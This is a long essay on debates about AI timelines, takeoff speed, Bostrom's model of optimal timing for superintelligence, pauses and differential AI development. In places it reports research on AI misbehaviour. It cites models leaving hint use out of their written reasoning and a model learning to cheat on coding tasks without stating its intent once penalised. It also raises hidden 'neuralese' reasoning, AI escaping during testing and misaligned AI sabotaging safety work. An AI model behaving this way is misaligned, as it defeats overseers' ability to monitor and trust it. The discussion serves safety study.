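Habryka was right about training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which described an experimental model that learned to reason without worked examples, through rewards for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%, far more than a marginal gain. Other companies built reasoning models in similar ways. These models write out long chains of reasoning and use ordinary tools, as Christiano expected, but the reasoning of DeepSeek's experimental model mixed languages and was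 hard to read. DeepSeek rewarded the version it released for sticking to one language, and accepted slightly worse performance as a result.

Reasoning that people can read may still be misleading. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's choice. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A supervisor who read the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

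A model's written reasoning can still help supervisors. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as see its actions. When they also penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Developers can therefore ruin the reasoning as evidence by training models to make it look good.

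Developers could also build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Researchers call this "neuralese". *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* treats it as one of the main dangers of relying on better software, since a large model with readable reasoning is probably safer than a smaller one that thinks in neuralese. Christiano's argument from safety therefore applies to work that keeps an agent's reasoning readable and honest, but not to advances that make agents better at long tasks through end-to-end training. Those advances have to pass the r × v test on their own.

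### Altman's preferred combination

Sam Altman's preference for a short timeline with a slow takeoff depends on a similar tradeoff. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he expected a short timeline to make a slow takeoff more likely because less unused computing power would have built up, and he thought developers could coordinate more easily.

Hadshar and Lintz made the strongest case they could, although neither fully believed it. In 2023 the few leading AI companies were all Western, and most acknowledged that AI might be catastrophic. Leading models needed so much computing power that nobody could build one in secret. With each year of delay, more companies might join the lead, some less careful or in countries less willing to cooperate, and cheaper computing might let others build such models in secret. Hadshar and Lintz also argued that time during takeoff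 is more valuable than time before it, for much the same reasons as Christiano, and that ordinary people need practice at living with capable AI.

One commenter argued that acceleration could be the better choice even for people who don't know how fast takeoff will be. He imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and accelerating instead of holding back lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, accelerating raises it from 3% to 25%. This gain depends on the 50% figure, for which he gave no evidence. If accelerating raised survival in the second world only to 6%, it would be no better on average than holding back.

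Altman's plans for chips made his argument harder to believe. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) discussed a report that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Lovely doubted that he would get it, but noted that even 1% of that sum would nearly double what the world had spent on chip-making equipment the year before. If too much unused computing power makes takeoff fast, wanting a huge increase in the supply of chips makes little sense. Lovely later added, in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

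One reader there defended the chip plan, arguing that if every new chip goes straight into AI, and developers learn from each somewhat larger system, progress is fast but continuous. The dangerous case, on this view, is a world that ignores AI for twenty years while chips become 256 times cheaper, so that $7 trillion worth of computing costs only $27 billion by the time somebody tries to build advanced AI. Another reader replied that nobody was proposing to ignore AI for twenty years. The choice was between the present AI industry with Altman's extra factories and the same industry without them, and the extra factories would mean more hardware was available if there were a sudden breakthrough in algorithms.

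The critic also gave two thought experiments. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later, but takeoff would be no faster, because nothing would have accumulated in the meantime. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. So bringing AGI forward slows takeoff only if whatever limits AI in the later period stays scarce. If chips are the limit, developers who want a slow takeoff should use the chips they already have without increasing the supply.

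### Rivals and careful leaders

Some arguments for an early start don't depend on using up easy improvements. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 forum post, argued that if the boom in language models had come ten years later, China might have played a bigger part in it. American companies and regulators would find it easier to agree among themselves than with China. Even if they eventually had to deal with China, an early start would give them more time beforehand to experiment with powerful systems and demonstrate the dangers.

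One reader wrote that China mattered if the alternative to acceleration was AGI in thirty years, but less so if it was AGI in ten. Another thought American companies were several years ahead of China but much closer to one another, and worried more about a race among them. The gap with China has since narrowed a great deal. This strengthens the fear of being overtaken, but it weakens the hope of reaching AGI before China becomes a serious competitor, because it already is one.

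The post also argued that the leading companies cared more about safety than their successors might, and could set an example. OpenAI's hesitation over releasing GPT-4 might make it easier to shame a company that rushed. One reader replied that many safety-conscious employees had left OpenAI because of Altman's position on safety. Another agreed that speeding up careful developers more than careless ones would have some value, but was very unsure how much.

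Alexander explains how a lead is supposed to give safety researchers more useful time. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead. If they slow down now, researchers get two more years with today's weak models. If they keep their lead and slow down when dangerous AI is close, researchers get those two years with the advanced systems that matter more for safety. This extra time comes from a company's decision to wait, whereas in Christiano's argument it comes from a shortage of easy improvements, which forces everyone to slow down.

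This plan fails if the lead disappears first, and Alexander thought that had usually happened. DeepMind had an early lead, and OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small companies soon matched its image generator. Each attempt to get ahead had also moved competitors forward. A reader of OpenAI's statement similarly complained that ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making coordination harder. Short timelines help developers coordinate only if the developers try to do so.

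Even people who want less racing disagree about whether a slow takeoff would help. One reader of *Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively preferred a long timeline with a fast takeoff, because he thought a slow takeoff would give companies more time to compete and more commercial pressure to release unsafe models. Another replied that a slow takeoff would also bring early accidents, which might frighten governments into acting. Alexander describes the same hope, that people would take the danger seriously if an AI did something frightening five years before superintelligence rather than five months before. The first reader agreed that early accidents could have this effect but still expected competition to matter more.

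OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it might become important for leading developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. Alexander objected that the benefit of going fast now depends on companies keeping promises like this when they have the most money to gain by breaking them, and on governments responding sensibly to a crisis. If they don't, later time is worth less in Christiano's trade. Suppose a later day is worth two of today's days if people use it well and nothing if they waste it, and the chances are even. Then v is 1, and acceleration would have to slow later progress by more than a day for each day it removed, so that AGI came later than if nobody had sped anything up.

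## The case for reaching AGI soon and pausing before full deployment

Developers could also gain time with powerful AI by reaching AGI quickly, then holding it back from general use while they study it and make it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out when this plan would be best and summed it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die of the disease first. The disease stands for ageing and most other current causes of death, which Bostrom expects a superintelligence to cure.

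In his working paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because about eight billion people would die, and the loss of people who might have lived later doesn't count. His earlier papers on existential risk were mostly about those later generations. He had also planned to work out the best timing for avoiding extinction, but he put it off and told readers he might never do it.

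The simplest version of Bostrom's model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If people survive the launch, Bostrom assumes they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

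The threshold is this high because the benefit is so large and the only alternative is to give it up forever. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. In the working paper, Bostrom called it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he called it only "plausible".

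### How long to wait

A more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share, g, of the remaining risk each year. Until the launch people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, and afterwards at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. Waiting lowers the risk of the launch but gives people more time to die of something else. If p₀ is the risk of launching today and s = −ln(1 − g), life expectancy is highest with a delay of

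t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or with no delay if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who launches now has an 80% chance of getting the long life. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18% but carries a 2.5% chance of dying first, so the chance of getting the long life is still about 80% (0.975 × 0.82). The best delay is therefore under a year, and the formula gives eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, which raises the chance of getting the long life from 50% to 64%.

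| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When safety progress is very slow, launching now is often better because waiting reduces the risk so little. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest delays are justified between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

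Other reasonable assumptions change these answers a lot. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% progress, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to zero. It rises to 1.1 years if people also value each extra year less the longer they live. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

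### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom's strongest argument for speed is that a successful superintelligence could have saved most of them. Slowing AI down for a year might therefore lead to tens of millions more deaths, even if it makes the eventual launch safer.

Those deaths are about 0.75% of the world's population, the same yearly rate that Carlsmith used. Even counting only people now alive, a year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

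Bostrom's formula requires a much faster fall in risk to justify waiting. In the example with a 20% starting risk, it recommends launching when the risk is still 18.6% and falling by about two points a year. This is because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real one. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it has far too many people dying in the next few years and too few dying decades from now. Using the real rate of 0.75% changes the best delay from eight months to 11 years. That is slightly too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but eight months is much too short.

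Waiting also harms some people more than others. A sick 85-year-old may have no chance of surviving an 11-year delay, whereas a healthy child would probably survive it. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since old, ill and poor people have less to lose and can't wait as long.

Better medicine could lower everyone's risk of dying while they wait for superintelligence. Bostrom's example is a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change the best length of the wait by decades. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

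### Fast to AGI, then a pause

In the model so far, safety research progresses at the same rate before and after AGI arrives. Like Christiano, Bostrom expects this research to go much faster once researchers can test the real system and use its help, instead of guessing which methods will carry over from weaker systems. Bostrom's figures are assumptions, and the degree to which stronger AI helps safety research is an empirical question.

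In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The decline slows because researchers run out of easy improvements. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. At 5% a year, one of the rates he uses for the period before AGI, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

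In Christiano's terms, a day in those first few months is worth more than 20 days before AGI, and a day in the following year is worth between five and six. Christiano's own guess for technical safety work was that a day after AGI is worth two days before AGI.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk of launching today is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people can also choose when AGI arrives, and the starting risk is 50% or less, they do best to get AGI and begin the pause immediately.

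The length of these pauses depends less on the death rate, because safety research soon slows down. Even if deaths during the pause fell to the rate Bostrom expects after superintelligence, the best pause with a 20% starting risk would be 1.3 years instead of nine months.

The model also leaves out any chance that AGI causes a catastrophe before its official launch. A real system might escape during testing, or thieves might steal it. Bostrom does consider that AI close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and he sees this as a reason to keep the pause short. But it could equally be a reason not to hurry towards AGI. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people need enough time at every stage of AI development to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, even if AI systems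 do most of the safety research.

In another version, people don't know how dangerous their AGI is, so they test it as they make it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom assumes quite weak tests, in which a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% chance passes 90%. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell these two apart. They help only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the system fails.

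### Pauses that do harm

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. A ban might push research into secret projects or less careful countries, or into the military if the ban exempts national security. A temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom also shares the worries that overhang could build up during a pause and that enforcement could give a government too much power.

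One reader objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail, and that a proper pause would also stop progress on chips and algorithms. That seems fair, but Bostrom's plan also depends on a pause succeeding, at the moment when companies and governments have most to gain by breaking it.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone and use up its lead. This needs no new regulator and can't easily become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead amounted to only a few months. The best pause in the scenario above lasts nine months with a 20% starting risk and more than a year with a 50% risk, so competitors would probably catch up before the leader finished it.

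Bostrom thinks that even if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. This would be far less ambitious than Plan A, but the two governments would still have to arrange it before either was ready to launch.

### Whose interests count, and who decides

Oliver Habryka thought leaving out future generations settled the answer in advance. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he wrote, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he was not arguing that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might deserve some weight alongside other views. He also thought governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone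 who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

Another reader changed the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about another 1,000 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Even modest concern for the future undoes the case for launching within months, at least in the version of the model where safety progress stays constant.

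The same reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom said that the risk could also mean the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so under the simplest model, the launch would be worthwhile. The reader thought nearly everyone would find such a launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could rebuild.

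Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model shows only what raises life expectancy, and he had added later versions because the first leaves out so much. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a risky technology go ahead, even if the expected results are the same. The reader answered that launching despite a large risk can be optimal in the later versions too. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk is still 32%.

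Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that counting healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to move faster. He thought AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He accepted that wanting the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had left for later.

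In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticized Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström thought requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. He guessed that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom gave survey evidence on whether people would accept such a trade.

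Häggström also called the restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and then, if anyone objects, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for building superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only on that moral view.

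Kulveit had similarly objected that the surgery comparison left the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom answered that patients do make the final decision, and that his analysis could inform whoever decides about AI. But a patient can refuse an operation, and nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. A company or government does not gain the right to take that risk for everyone by showing that the average person would live longer.

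### Whether the plan lowers the risk

Bostrom's figures can also show how his plan changes the chance of catastrophe. The table uses the scenario in which AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The risks in the last column follow from his rates of safety progress.

| Plan | Years until full deployment | Risk at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in 5 years, no pause | 5 | 15.5% |
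| AGI in 5 years, 9-month pause | 5.8 | 9.4% |
| AGI now, no pause | 0 | 20% |
| AGI now, 1.3-year pause | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| AGI now, 5.8-year pause | 5.8 | 8.3% |

In Bostrom's model, the best plan is to get AGI now and pause for 1.3 years before full deployment. Compared with waiting five years for AGI and then pausing for nine months, this brings full deployment forward by four and a half years but adds about 1.1 percentage points of risk. Deploying earlier also shortens exposure to other existential dangers, but at Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% a year, that offsets only about 0.4 points, so the plan still makes extinction more likely. Its advantage is the lives it might save. At today's death rate, about 280 million people would die in those four and a half years, while the extra risk amounts to roughly 90 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only people now alive has good reason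 to accept that trade, but someone who mainly wants humanity to survive does not.

Reaching AGI sooner lowers the risk if people use all the time gained to lengthen the pause. If full deployment is 5.8 years away either way, getting AGI now rather than later cuts the risk from 9.4% to 8.3%. This supports moving some of the delay from before AGI to after it, but it also supports lengthening the pause without speeding anything up. Bostrom thinks small changes to the pause probably matter more than similar changes to the date of AGI, which is harder to control.

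But if the pause never happens, getting AGI now leaves a risk of 20% instead of 15.5%. If the pause is equally likely to hold in both plans, getting AGI early lowers the overall risk only when that likelihood is above about 80%. In practice the early plan would need even better odds, because its pause has to last almost six years, compared with nine months in the other plan.

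## The case for speeding up only selected AI capabilities

A pause after AGI helps only if companies and governments keep to it. People who doubt that either will can still try to change which AI abilities arrive first. They would speed up the abilities that help people foresee danger, reach agreements or do safety research, even if that made AGI arrive slightly earlier.

In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) defend Forethought's plan to speed up only selected AI capabilities. The plan applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to AI, mostly to what people build with AI models rather than to the models themselves.

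### Tools worth having early

Some tools in the plan would help people anticipate what is coming. An AI forecaster with a good record might warn a government that models will be able to help design a virus within six months. If two rival governments both trusted the forecaster, they would have one less thing to argue about. AI could also check facts or help people think through moral questions before they make an irreversible choice.

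Other tools would help people reach agreements and keep them. Negotiating software could take confidential information from both sides, search thousands of possible treaties and propose one without showing either side the other's secrets. An AI inspector could check a data centre for banned training runs and report only whether it found any. Such an inspector would ease Carlsmith's worry that an international pause might require countries to reveal technical secrets to their rivals.

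The remaining tools deal with particular dangers. AI could do alignment research, make powerful models harder to steal, catch attempts to make a dangerous virus, and detect outbreaks early enough to contain them.

Nielsen's warning about the label "defensive" applies to several of these capabilities. A small group could use coordination tools to take power and keep it. Software that lets governments make binding promises also lets them make binding threats, so they might race to extort one another. People might also use such software to commit humanity to some course before they understand the choice.

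### How to bring a tool forward

If a tool will obviously make money, companies are probably building it already, and extra effort might bring it forward by only weeks or months. The same effort could bring forward tools that few customers would pay for by many months or even years. Even a small speed-up can matter. If virus screening would normally arrive two months after models learn to help design viruses, bringing it forward by three months would put it in place a month before that happens.

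A lack of data often holds an AI tool back. To build an AI adviser that catches bad decisions, somebody has to collect examples of bad decisions and explain what was wrong with them. Researchers who want AI to do their kind of work could save their notes and failed attempts as well as their finished papers. Good tests help too, because developers tend to improve whatever they can measure. *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that human judgement becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over the rest of the development work, which is a reason to start early.

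Developers can also write software around an existing model to make it better at one task. The next model may make that software obsolete, but it could still be worth having if it works during a crisis. As AI takes over research, whoever decides how to use a company's chips will increasingly decide which tools improve first. Some tools mainly need an interface that a busy official will use, or enough privacy protection that a government will trust them with secrets.

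Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think tools such as negotiating software would have little effect on when AGI arrives. A successful tool might attract investors to AI, but building it would also take talented people away from other AI work. Automated research is different because methods that speed up one field may speed up another. For research tools, they would weigh the benefit of having a tool sooner against the preparation lost if AGI also comes sooner.

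Suppose, as in the earlier example based on Carlsmith's figures, that losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point to the risk from AI. A tool that brings AGI forward by a week then adds about 0.02 points, so it is worth building if it removes more risk than that. A good system for checking compliance with treaties might easily remove that much, but a slightly better research assistant might not, particularly if companies would have built it anyway.

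Supporters of this approach prefer speeding up good tools to slowing down bad ones because it makes fewer enemies and needs no one else's agreement. But Conjecture worried about groups acting without others' agreement, since one group's mistake is enough to do the damage.

They also consider promoting whole ways of building AI, such as agents that work in readable steps, but admit that this could affect the general pace of progress more than promoting a single application would. Outsiders also have a harder time promoting a whole way of building AI, as the spread of end-to-end training showed.

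### An international project that restricts only some abilities

Most proposals for an international AI project would put all of the most advanced AI development under its control. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that this would delay the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous ones. It proposes giving the project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a set amount of computing power and are meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered viruses.

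Automated AI research comes first on the list because, on this view, it would turn a system that people can easily control into superintelligence before anyone has time to respond. It could also turn a small lead over rivals into a decisive one. Without it, people would have more time to deal with every other problem AI causes.

Companies outside the project could still build what the note calls "artificial wisdom", which is advanced AI for forecasting, policy advice, moral reasoning, teaching and making agreements. Governments could support this work with grants and prizes, or promise to buy a system that passes a certain test. Ideally these systems would become far better than people at one kind of task, as chess programs are, before anyone builds a system that is better at everything. A government might even want its rivals to have some of them, because both sides gain if each has software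 that finds treaties they would both be glad to sign.

Forethought thinks enforcement looks manageable because few companies can afford the largest training runs. Inspectors could test each model at regular points during training, and companies that broke the rules could lose the right to train more models. The rules would not need to define every banned ability exactly, just as laws against financial fraud don't list every possible fraud.

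A reader asked how anyone would draw the line around AI research, and coding agents have made that harder to answer. A company can't easily make an agent that writes excellent software for banks but poor software for training models. A strict rule would therefore take away some of the companies' most valuable products, which weakens the note's claim that they would have little reason to cheat. It would also hinder automated safety research, because studying a model's dangerous behaviour takes much the same programming skill as making the model more capable.

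The note, which Forethought published as work in progress, concedes that somebody might retrain a permitted model to do something forbidden, but it suggests that the benefits of the helpful models could be worth a little more danger from retrained ones.

### The safety tax

The order in which AI speeds up different kinds of research also affects the "safety tax", the extra effort developers must make to keep AI safe. This tax can be high at one level of capability and low at another, and AI can change it by doing some of the safety work.

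Suppose reaching the next level of AI takes 100 researcher-years of capabilities work, and making it safe takes another 50. The table uses these invented figures to show what happens when AI makes one kind of researcher ten times as productive and the other only twice as productive.

| Help from AI | Capabilities work needed | Safety work needed | Share of all work that must go to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
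| None | 100 researcher-years | 50 researcher-years | 33% |
| Capabilities 10 times as fast, safety twice as fast | 10 | 25 | 71% |
| Capabilities twice as fast, safety 10 times as fast | 50 | 5 | 9% |

In the second row, safety takes half as much work as it did without AI, yet a company would be more tempted to skip it. The company could have the new system after 10 researcher-years, and waiting for the safety work would more than triple that. In the third row, safety adds only a tenth to the work of building the system. AI could also help people do the safety work even when it adds a lot, for example by helping rival companies agree to stop and do it together.

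Supporters of this model expect the tax to be highest when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. An AI about as intelligent as a person would struggle to take over. It would need an enormous number of chips to compete with the leading companies, and if it tried to manipulate a company from the inside, people would be watching for that. By the time AI is vastly more intelligent than people, researchers, many of them AI systems, should understand much better how to build minds that are safe by design.

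In between, AI might do some kinds of research far better than people and other kinds no better. Capabilities research could then be well ahead because it is easier to measure. That is a reason to prepare safety tools and agreements beforehand, though nobody has measured how the tax changes with capability. The low tax at the start also depends on companies watching their systems closely. A careless company could face serious danger much sooner.

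### Which research AI may speed up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast whether AI will speed up safety or capabilities research first. It estimates the order in which ten kinds of AI research will become ten times as fast as today, so that one year brings ten years' progress. It predicts that most kinds of capabilities research will reach that speed before safety research does.

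Suppose capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research doesn't speed up until 2032. In those two years, AI would advance as far as it otherwise would in twenty, while alignment researchers continued at about their present pace. If alignment research sped up first, researchers might solve the main alignment problems before they needed the solutions.

The author scored each kind of research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI could speed it up more easily. The table shows each factor's weight and the average scores for the five kinds of safety research and the five kinds of capabilities research.

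| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can tell whether an attempt worked | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress needs more labour, not more computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| The work is mostly engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| AI companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Misaligned AI is unlikely to sabotage it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
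| AI can learn from plenty of existing work | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

The quality of feedback makes the biggest difference. Engineers trying to train a model more cheaply can see how much each attempt costs and how well the model performs, while someone working on alignment theory may have a persuasive argument but no way to test it. Training efficiency scored 9.1 on feedback, and alignment theory scored 1.4.

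However, improving the methods for the first and largest stage of training takes huge experiments, which extra AI researchers can't run without more chips. That kind of research scored 5.4 overall, below three kinds of safety research. The highest of those three, testing models for dangerous abilities, scored 5.9. The other four kinds of capabilities research scored between 6.2 and 7.4.

The author spent about a week on the forecast and was quite unsure of both the scores and the weights. The scores combine the author's own judgements with those of three AI models. The result depends heavily on the two largest weights. Leaving out feedback cuts the gap between the averages from 1.24 to 0.08. Raising the weight on computing power from 2.5 to about 5.4 eliminates the gap, and someone who expects a shortage of chips to limit AI research might think that weight reasonable. The scores also don't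 give dates, so safety research might follow capabilities research by a month or by several years, and a big enough advance in AI might speed up both at nearly the same time.

A commenter thought the forecast had misjudged the length of tasks. Once AI can do most week-long jobs, researchers trying to improve it will have to test it on longer ones and may wait months to learn whether a change helped. Many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. This would help safety research catch up, but it probably wouldn't reverse the forecast. Even if every kind of capabilities research got the lowest possible score for task length, its average score would still be about 0.7 higher than safety research's.

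People can still change which research AI speeds up first. One suggestion in the forecast is for companies to let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. Safety researchers could also make their problems easier to measure, for example by training a model to deceive people and then testing which methods detect the deception.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach in its work on automated alignment research, starting with failures such as deception for which public tests already exist. It did so partly for safety, because an automated researcher is more dangerous when only a person's fallible judgement can catch its mistakes before its work is used. But if everyone works on what they can measure, research on the questions that nobody can measure will fall further behind.

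### Training models to reason about alignment and philosophy

One such question is whether an AI that behaves well while people can correct it would still behave well once they can't. Experiments on today's models give only indirect evidence, and testing this directly on a superintelligence could be fatal. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, accepts that alignment may require a lot of research that experiments and formal proofs can't easily check.

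Some researchers want to make AI better at this work before it becomes much better at more dangerous things. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) built three tests for this purpose at the safety organisation Redwood Research, in collaboration with Anthropic, and describe them in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They use "conceptual reasoning" to mean reasoning about questions that have little evidence and no answer anyone can verify in practice, so people must rely on argument.

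Their main test contains 1,461 arguments about philosophy, decision theory and the dangers of AI. Experts rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings match theirs. A second test checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to AGI arriving by 2030 and starting a war than to AGI arriving by 2030. The third covers how to act when somebody can predict your choice or when you're dealing with a copy of yourself. Oesterheld released an earlier set of such questions in December 2024.

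The best model they tested in August 2026 scored 73.6 on the combined index. They put the highest realistic score at about 91, because even the experts disagree on some arguments. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and they loosely expected models to start reaching the limit of the main test within about a year. If they are right, special training could bring that level of skill forward by months, but hardly by years. But judging short arguments is much easier than working out how to align a superintelligence. That harder skill may come later, so special training could bring it forward by more.

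MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, argues that many of the skills that help with important decisions also make AI dangerous, and that companies are already improving those. Oesterheld therefore wants to improve the skills that ordinary training will neglect or even damage. Training could damage them, for example, by teaching models to flatter the people they advise.

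The hope may fail even with good training. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about a 60% chance that the world could ever build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Alignment researchers may not need AI that can do this, because whether an AI will do something terrible is a factual question, even if nobody can safely test it in advance. Developers could train models on similar but smaller questions whose answers they know, and keep the methods that work.

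#### Whether better philosophy means faster AI research

In 2026 one critic argued that this training would probably speed up AI research too, because the same weaknesses in today's models limit their use in both alignment and AI research. The models reason badly about messy questions and become unreliable when nobody can check their answers. A model that learned to judge whether an alignment proposal made sense might also learn to judge which new AI design was worth trying.

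A researcher who works on this kind of training replied that the overlap is probably small. Companies can already teach a model to be inventive in mathematics or programming by letting it make a huge number of attempts and rewarding the few that succeed. In philosophy, nobody can reliably tell the rare brilliant idea from the confused ones, so training has to depend on weaker signals, such as another model's ratings. A company that wants better AI research would have little use for those signals when it can reward real results.

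The researcher compared it to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few speakers. Somebody could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it any better at debating ethics in English. The model would mostly be learning to use its existing skills in a new setting. For example, older Claude models sometimes made absurd mistakes about simple numbers in decision theory problems, and the researcher didn't remember seeing such mistakes elsewhere.

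The index offers a little evidence that the skills are partly separate. At three companies, the model that led on many other tests was not the company's best at conceptual reasoning. But one of those models, Claude Fable 5, refused some of the questions, and another model answered them instead. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when developers train a model on philosophy.

The critic worried more about new methods than about philosophical knowledge. Chain-of-thought prompting looked harmless, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. A method that drew out better philosophy might spread to other fields in the same way. The researcher accepted that general methods usually carry over, but preferred to work on things that wouldn't carry over, such as recordings of conversations between philosophers and tests of philosophical reasoning.

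That distinction matters. In an earlier update on the funding site Manifund, the team described its project as improving conceptual reasoning through elicitation, or drawing out abilities a model already has. That is close to the kind of method the critic feared. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* offered prompts that make models better critics, but only to people who request them. Epoch AI notes that the main dataset is not public either. Restricting access slows the spread of a useful method, but Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is a partner in the project and could easily adopt it.

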